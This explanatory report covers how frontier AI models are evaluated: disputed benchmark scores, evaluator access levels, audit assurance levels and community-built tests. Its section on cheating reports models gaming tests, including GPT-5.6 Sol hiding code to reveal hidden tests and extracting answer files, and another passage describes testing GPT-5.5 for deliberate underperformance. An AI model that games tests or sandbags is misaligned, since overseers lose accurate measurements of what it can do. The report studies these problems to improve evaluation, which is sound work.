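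DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or its model may have seen more of the public tasks in training, and CAISI's figures don't distinguish between these explanations. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked benchmarks to fit them. But CAISI is an American government body judging a Chinese competitor, and a different set of sensible tests would probably have given a different lag.

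### What developers leave out

Developers report least about their models' effects on society. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports and 248 later sources on how much detail each gave about seven topics. A score of 0 meant no information, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail to understand or repeat the work. When scoring cost reporting, they also gave credit for technical details that a reader could use to estimate costs.

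Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The averages by topic below are calculated from the study's published totals, and those for outside evaluators are approximate.

| Topic | Developers' release reports | Release reports with nothing on the topic | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.7 | 67% | 2.9 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.9 | 50% | 2.7 |
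| Unequal performance between groups | 0.7 | 65% | 2.9 |
| Environmental costs | 0.7 | 59% | 2.6 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 83% | 2.5 |
| Financial costs | 0.5 | 54% | 1.0 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.1 | 92% | none found |

The gap comes mostly from topics that developers left out. Every release report received a score on all seven topics, with a zero for each one it omitted, whereas an outside study of bias did not get a zero for ignoring privacy. The outside papers also had to be peer-reviewed, which favours detailed work. The release reports that did cover bias averaged about 2.1, still below the outside evaluators' 2.9 but much closer to it than 0.7. The scores measure only how fully someone described an evaluation, so a detailed report of a badly designed test would still get a 3.

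Outsiders can help least with the last two rows of the table. They can test a finished model for bias, but its answers won't show them where its training data came from, what the training cost, or how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay. They can estimate energy use only if the developer discloses something about the computing involved, and even developers may lack part of the information. One interviewee said that some data-centre companies won't reveal a centre's postcode, which is needed to work out the emissions from its electricity.

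Developers now report on the environment much less often. The average score for this reporting fell from above 2 for the nine models released in mid-2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release in the study. Developers had reported on these topics before, so the decline probably has more to do with incentives than with missing methods.

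The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and added that the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said that the environment is a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company and its customers. Ten interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, can't show how common these motives are, but the answers fit the pattern in the reports. They also suggest that developers won't fill these gaps unless customers or the law require it.

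### What to check when two scores disagree

Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator report different scores for the same model. The checks below start with questions a reader can answer from documents and end with those that usually require new tests.

1. **Model version.** Compare the exact version, the date and the reasoning effort. In 2025, for instance, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in a public ranking that differed from the one it released.
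2. **Task subset.** Find out which edition of the benchmark each team used and how many tasks it ran. Counting the missing tasks first as all failed and then as all solved gives the largest difference they could make.
3. **Harness.** Compare the prompts, tools and token budgets. CAISI thinks these are why its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.
4. **Host.** If the teams used different hosts, run a simple benchmark with a well-established score on both.
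5. **Scoring.** Compare the answer keys and grading models, and check whether each score counts one answer per task, a vote among several or the best of several. With saved outputs, either team can apply the other's rule.
6. **Chance.** Divide the difference between the scores by √(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>²), where SE<sub>1</sub> and SE<sub>2</sub> are their standard errors. If the result is below about 2, chance is a sufficient explanation. This check comes late because it means little if the teams tested different systems.
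7. **Contamination.** Compare the model's scores on tasks it may have seen with its scores on hidden tasks of equal difficulty. If both teams ran the same model on the same tasks, a leak would raise both scores, so it can explain a disagreement only when the models or the tasks differ.

The audit in *Evaluation Cards* found that public records often lack the settings these checks require. The reader then has to ask the testers for them or leave the cause undetermined.

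### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI on which most rival models scored around 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 available to customers and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the December score came from a version OpenAI had not released.

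The difference between versions of o3 accounts for a good part of the gap. ARC Prize, which had also tested the earlier o3, said that the released one was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's own later results are consistent with this. The table it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 gives o3 a score of 15.8% on FrontierMath, at high reasoning effort and with Python as the only tool. At least 9 of the 15 points therefore show up in OpenAI's own results, though the edition of the benchmark may also have changed.

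The two teams may also have used different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 edition, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all of the other 110, its score would still be 15.5%. The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap unless Epoch AI also replaced or changed many of the original ones.

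The harness and the amount of computing probably mattered too. Epoch AI suspected that OpenAI had used a stronger harness or let the model compute for longer. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive" test-time compute settings. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but headlines reported the higher one.

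For the smaller o3-mini, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's score of 32% with Python and Epoch AI's score of 11%. OpenAI counted only first attempts, so a vote among many answers can't explain the gap. The most likely causes are the harness, the computing allowed for each attempt and the choice of problems, but Epoch AI said it didn't know enough about OpenAI's methods to choose among them.

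The host is an unlikely cause because o3 is a closed model and few companies run their own copies of it. The answer key was less reliable than people knew in 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors could have affected both teams' scores, and they make it unsafe to compare either score with newer ones.

Chance can't account for the original 15-point gap. The standard error is about 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290, so the gap is about four times the combined error of 3.7. The remaining gap between OpenAI's later 15.8% and Epoch AI's 10% is only about twice its combined error, so chance may explain much of it.

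It was reasonable to suspect contamination because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI held back a separate set of problems to test for this. Contamination can't be ruled out without comparing o3's scores on the two sets, but the differences in version, computing and problems could produce the gap on their own.

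OpenAI could have resolved most of the uncertainty about o3's score by running the released model in its own harness on Epoch AI's 290 problems and publishing the settings. The 25% that OpenAI reported was evidence of what an unreleased model could do with a lot of computing. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for o3 needed the released model's score, which was between 10% and 16%.

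## Bringing in outside evaluators and government institutes

Epoch AI could not test the version of o3 behind OpenAI's 25% score because OpenAI never released it. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Anthropic declined to let AISI, the UK government's institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. When a developer agrees to testing, the terms it negotiates with the evaluator determine much of what the evaluation can show.

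### Terms to settle before the first test

The agreement has to cover what the evaluator may access, how long it has, who pays, what stays secret and who decides what to publish.

Time is often the tightest limit. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who have one to three weeks mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems. They rarely have time to build a harness for the model or to repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. METR needs at least one to two weeks just for its standard time-horizon measurement, partly because its test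 infrastructure breaks and runs have to start again.

The developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the agreement should name the version under test and let the evaluator repeat a sample of the tests on the version that customers will get.

The right to publish varies widely, even between agreements that METR made in the same year. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

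METR had more freedom in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company could withhold its own confidential information but could not veto the report. Until a company had approved the release of its information, it could also leave the study without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left after seeing METR's findings. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims, which it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It did so partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

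In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Even a developer's right to redact can affect the result. In November METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish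 conceded the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

A sensible minimum agreement would let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the developer's approval and limit redactions to categories both sides list in advance. The evaluator should state in its report where a redaction weakens the evidence for a conclusion. If either side ends the evaluation early, the other should be free to say so.

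### Three levels of access

The EU's code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

The common terms for access to a model are black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's private reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible token, or permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data (fine-tuning). White-box access covers everything, including the model's internal calculations.

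| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with private reasoning, versions from several stages of training, a version without training to refuse, and safety filters that can be switched off | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers and tell a refusal from an inability |
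| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds detailed settings and a description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Draw out hidden abilities and aim attacks at particular safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access and direct access to the filters | Adds the make-up of the training data, the design of the developer's harness, and full reports and transcripts of its tests | More than 20 business days | Look inside the model for abilities or deliberate underperformance, and check the developer's results in detail |

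Access to a model's private reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets its score. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found clear signs that it suspected it was being tested in 52% of those attempts and in none of the comparison group. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a reason not to read too much into the good result.

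Token probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is a single token, an evaluator with access to the probabilities can read the 0.1% from one request. The method is much less useful for agents, which can reach the same outcome through a huge number of action sequences.

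The researchers interpret each level as corresponding to one of the standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The code itself contains no such levels. Even AL1, the lowest level, would give evaluators more time than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received, so it would improve on some current practice.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide AL2 today. Their evidence is that companies have provided parts of it on different occasions, which doesn't show that any company has provided them all together. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave AISI and its American counterpart CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. The case for AL3 rests on research with open models. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

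More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can only prompt a model will rarely uncover a secret trigger that someone has trained into it, however much documentation they have. Thousands of pages of internal records are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week.

### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what the developer hands over, but readers of the final report also need to know how much confidence its conclusions deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that confidence. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

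| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they didn't examine, long-running concealment |
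| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test through its API. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedures. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the audited and public models to check that customers get the same model.

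AAL-3 relies on compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing done by a company's processors with the work in its records. A large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company has trained an undisclosed model. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident records from the hardware, surprise inspections and several audit teams working independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

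Proponents of auditing whole companies argue that an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about its developer. An evaluator might confirm that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks while the company's staff use a version with fewer restrictions and access to more tools. The company can also add a tool or loosen a filter the week after the test. Even excellent protection for the public product is of little use if someone can steal the weights from the training servers and run the model without safeguards.

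Only AAL-1 was practical when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if enough investment came soon. Several of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations or audits, including METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, so they have a professional interest in demand for audits. Their distinctions between levels are useful even to someone who doubts the timetable. For example, an AAL-1 audit can reasonably conclude that "in three weeks with API access, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks", but not that "this company manages its risks well".

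The two scales also don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates token probabilities) in AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A contract should therefore name an access level and also list exactly what the evaluator will receive.

### Protecting both the model and the test

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, which a competitor or a foreign government could steal. Even token probabilities can help an expert work out the size and design of a model. Evaluators want to keep their test tasks private, because the tasks lose much of their value once a developer can train on them. The mutual privacy problem is that an evaluator can either test through the developer's API, which sends every task through the developer's servers, or run the model on its own machines, which requires the weights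 to leave the company.

Developers and outside evaluators both have reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The usual remedy is a contract. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, it looks for a host that agrees not to keep any data. A developer can make the same promise, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep it. Evaluators can also work on monitored computers at the developer's offices, which protects the weights better than it protects the tasks. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, called a clean team, in which a few people see confidential records but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

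NIST's blind-test programme, which began in July 2026, protects the tasks. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can decline to take part.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, could protect both sides. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output.
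2. The processor produces a signed statement that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program releases the agreed output, such as a score, and nothing else.

Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, on Nvidia processors, but only with small models that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a result without revealing the weights. These proofs still need to become much more efficient for large models, and they don't hide the tasks from a developer that runs the model itself.

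If an enclave releases only a score, the evaluator can't read what the model did to get it. For agents, the developer and evaluator would also have to agree on a way to inspect the logs, perhaps inside the same enclave.

### When a model cheats, someone has to decide what counts

In a background note from late 2025, NIST defined cheating by the evaluator's intention, so a model can cheat without breaking a written rule or "knowing" that its solution was unwelcome. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents searched a project's history and found information about later versions of the code. A working programmer might reasonably search the history too, but this counted as cheating because the evaluators wanted to know whether the agent could fix the bug on its own.

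NIST also describes how other evaluators have measured cheating. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task scores lower than one that exploits them.

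METR looks for cheating after every time-horizon evaluation. It launches six runs of each task, and language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then decide which results to change. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list in April 2026. OpenAI reports that the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

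The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model in ReAct, one of its standard harnesses. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
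|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a task six times. It succeeds honestly three times, succeeds by cheating twice and fails once. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 83% if cheating counts as success.

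None of the three treatments is right for every purpose, because an attempt in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure suits a customer who needs the job done properly, but it may understate what a dangerous model could do if someone made it follow the rules. Leaving such attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding faults in the test.

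METR considered none of its three estimates reliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The main finding of this outside evaluation therefore depended partly on figures from the company being evaluated. Because METR disclosed this, readers can weigh the conclusion for themselves, which they couldn't have done if it had published only the 11.3 hours. METR also thinks that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

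### What changed when METR changed its test

METR also uses its judgement in choosing tasks and software. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced its own test software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect (METR, 2026). To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect | Change |
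|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The changes go in both directions, and chance probably explains much of them. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a significant difference between the programs. Both did better with Vivaria, so METR suspects that its harness suited them slightly better. But on the new set of tasks, o3's horizon was nearly the same with Vivaria (116 minutes) as with Inspect (119 minutes). Changing the tasks while keeping Vivaria had raised o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes.

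The models had not changed, and METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in its published estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and mostly rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time dropped from 165 to 131 days.

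This is a good example of how an evaluator should revise a test. METR published the old and new estimates together, explained what it had changed and released the data. But it retested only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer available. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves.

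Better models have since made the work harder. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its account of the pilot study shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even without a fee, because a company it offends may not invite it back.

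Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they do need access, as AISI's experience with Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. They may also have political or national interests in the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for paid auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. A separate body, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, would check their work and could withdraw their accreditation. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

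A pooled fund is one way to arrange that. Every large developer could pay into it, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a board that the developers don't control would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could then no longer reward a favorable report with another contract. It could still withhold access, so the fund would work best alongside a legal duty to cooperate. Without such a duty, auditors can at least count an unjustified refusal against the company, a practice from financial auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

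### OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline

Developers can also influence an evaluation through the harness. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex as a minimum. Many users will run the model in Codex, and an evaluator with a bare harness and a week of access may badly understate what it can do, which is dangerous when the question is whether it can carry out a cyberattack. On OpenAI's own practice networks for simulated attacks, GPT-5.5 did better in a harness that summarised long histories than in one that didn't. Evaluators can still use other harnesses too, and the command-line version of Codex is open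 source, so they can inspect it.

The argument against it is that the company under test shapes the test. OpenAI can develop its models and Codex together, so a Codex score may reflect how well they work together and be a weaker guide to how the model performs in other companies' software. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers, where that fit could give its own models an advantage. When an evaluator has only a few days, even a baseline takes time away from tests the developer didn't suggest.

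On balance, evaluators should accept OpenAI's request to use Codex for capability tests of its models, provided that they also run a harness of their own choice and publish both scores. They should decide for themselves which result answers their question. If the Codex score is much higher, the evaluator's harness was probably too weak. If it is much lower, using Codex alone would have understated the model's ability. For comparisons between companies, Codex should be at most one of several harnesses.

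### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a careful, independent outside evaluation can change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after such evaluations. It identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were unfavourable results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

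Of those findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

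The 86% can include warnings that companies did not ignore. If an evaluator reported a way around a safety filter and the developer strengthened the filter a month later without mentioning the report, the study would count that as no response. Companies have good reasons to keep some repairs quiet, especially when a description would help attackers. A developer may also have known about the problem already, withdrawn the model or concluded that the evaluator was wrong. For reports from the summer of 2026, it may not have finished its work yet.

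A public response also doesn't prove that the repair worked. The study does establish that outsiders can trace a specific response for only 25 of the 179 findings. The researchers recommend formal duties to respond and follow up, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote both of the January proposals for deeper access, so he was already involved in the debate. The recommendation is still a reasonable remedy for the problem they found, because outsiders could see how a company responded if it had to explain its response in public.

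METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences, which made the response easier to trace. Other evaluators could write something similar into their agreements, with a deadline for the developer's reply, the right to test any repair and permission to publish the result. If the details of a repair must stay secret, the evaluator could still confirm that it had repeated the attack and that the attack no longer worked.

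## Building a test with the people who will use the system

Outside evaluators usually choose their own tasks and decide what counts as a good result. That works for testing whether a model can break into a computer network. It works less well for a health chatbot in India, because an evaluator elsewhere may not know what people there ask or which advice they could follow.

Translating an existing test is useful, but it can miss questions that matter to the people who will use the system. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) translates 29 subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, into 16 Indian languages, including high-school European history. A good score shows that a model keeps its knowledge when the language changes. But a Kannada speaker with dengue may want to know whether eating papaya leaves helps. That question comes from Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions that Hamna, Bhat and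 colleagues built with Indian health organisations and chatbot users (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026).

Samiksha and two similar projects, one on Wikipedia and one on AI-generated images, suggest six steps for building such a test. Each step produces something that another team will need later.

| Step | What the testers do | What they should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who belongs | Name the setting and the groups within it | How they recruited people, who took part, which groups are missing |
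| Collect real needs | Interview people and read what the community has already written | Interview questions, notes, list of topics |
| Write tasks | Have members write or choose cases in their own words | Instructions and examples the writers saw, all tasks, reasons for discarding any |
| Agree on a good answer | Discuss difficult cases and write criteria | Each dated version of the criteria, and the disagreements |
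| Score | Have members rate answers, and compare any automated judge with them | Every rating and its reason, the judge's version and prompt |
| Return the results | Show members where the system failed and let them challenge the test | What they challenged and what changed |

### Deciding who belongs

Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya ran the Samiksha pilot between June and August 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project works on public involvement in AI, and Karya gives paid digital work to people in low-income communities. The pilot started with five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already had chatbots.

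The researchers had planned to ask these partners for sample questions with ideal answers. The partners were willing to help but could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so the interviews became looser conversations, which proved informative. One organisation explained that a chatbot lets people ask about sexual health without stigma. Another explained that its own chatbot had failed because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web.

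The partners stressed that their impressions could not replace the views of users. Karya therefore recruited 15 people to write questions, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They were 19 to 36 years old, 14 had gone to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Many of the partner organisations serve poor or rural people, so the writers probably differed from many of the patients. One topic was care for older people, so the questions about elderly people's meals and loneliness reflect the concerns of younger people.

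On Wikipedia it is easier to tell who belongs, because editors have public records of their work and established ways to settle disputes. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that people paid to do short online jobs usually lack the shared identity and norms of a community. By that standard, the Samiksha writers were closer to a well-briefed panel of users than to a community. They could still write better questions than those in a translated exam, but they had no way to settle what Kannada speakers in general want from a chatbot.

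### Collecting and writing the tasks

The Samiksha team sorted the partners' suggestions into eight topics, such as maternal health and chronic conditions, and added a ninth for everything else. Each writer then drafted about 50 questions for 10 rupees apiece, and coordinators sent back those that sounded like a textbook. The final set had 810 questions, 270 in each language, spread evenly over the topics. Many involve a family as well as an illness. In one, a parent asks what to do when the older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it.

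The coordinators' examples influenced what the writers asked. After an example about snakebite, several writers asked about rat bites. The set has the same number of questions on every topic, so it doesn't show which problems are common. The writers also tended to ask about less urgent matters than patients do.

The team also took 260 real English questions from the logs of a working chatbot, and the writers adapted them into all three languages, but none went into the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and some needed specialist knowledge to translate, such as one about how to take "the shadow pill". Testers who work from records of everyday use often face this problem, because a real question may depend on context that the log doesn't contain. Questions written for a test are complete and easy to run again.

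An earlier project avoided the problem by using cases that editors were already judging. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, a tool for testing the AI models that flag damaging edits on Wikipedia. It adds a small form to the page where editors compare an article before and after a change, so they can label an edit while checking it. In a one-week study, 12 editors of the English Wikipedia collected 757 edits this way.

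In some subjects, the community's main contribution is writing the tasks. For AI4Math, Latin American students wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish, checked each other's work and tested six models in Spanish and English. Every problem has one correct answer, so any team can score the test without knowing the students. The students also tried their problems on GPT-4 and revised or removed the trivial ones, which may have made the set harder for GPT-4 than for other models. Health advice and Wikipedia edits are harder to score because reasonable people disagree about what is good.

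### Agreeing on a good answer

Before Wikibench, Wikipedia had a labelling system that gave each edit to a single editor, who worked alone on a separate website, and treated that editor's opinion as the correct answer. Wikibench stores two kinds of label for each edit. Each editor gives an individual label that nobody else can change, stating whether the edit damages the article, whether it was made in good faith, and how confident the editor is. The edit also has a primary label, which is meant to express the group's consensus.

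The first individual label serves as the primary label until someone changes it, which anyone may do. The tool then notifies the earlier labellers, who can object on a discussion page. The tool doesn't count votes, because under Wikipedia's rules polling is no substitute for discussion. The individual labels remain visible after the discussion, so a later reader can see how much the editors disagreed.

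To find disputed edits, the tool counts a confident "damaging" as 1 and a confident "not damaging" as −1, and halves the value if the editor was unsure. It then calculates the standard deviation of these values, which is 0 if the labels are identical. Kuo and colleagues also used confidence to interpret disagreements. When editors disagree, the case is probably ambiguous if they are unsure, but they probably have different standards if they are all confident. In one case of confident disagreement, some editors called a change to a link damaging because it broke the style guide, while others thought it made the text easier to read and that the guide was optional.

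Editors sometimes learned facts from each other during discussion. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee until a colleague from Singapore pointed out that the picture contained a company logo and violated copyright. An argument about an article with too many links led the editors to rewrite the definition of damage. Under the researchers' definition, editors had only judged whether an edit damaged the article. Under the new one, they compare the article before and after the change, and an edit that makes it neither better nor worse is not damaging.

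Kuo and colleagues then checked whether the labels depended on the 12 editors who made them. Those editors had labelled 90 edits that already had labels from the old system, and the two sets of labels differed on 33. Five other editors discussed those 33 edits without seeing either set, and their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the old ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the five had volunteered for the same study and the check covered only edits on which the two sets differed.

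The Samiksha team had less room for discussion. One partner favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic answers, and another wanted complete facts with references. According to the partners, community health workers like short answers, while patients and carers prefer longer, more comforting ones. Hamna and colleagues therefore wrote no model answers. Raters judged whether each response was clear, helpful, accurate and complete without being too long, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each criterion.

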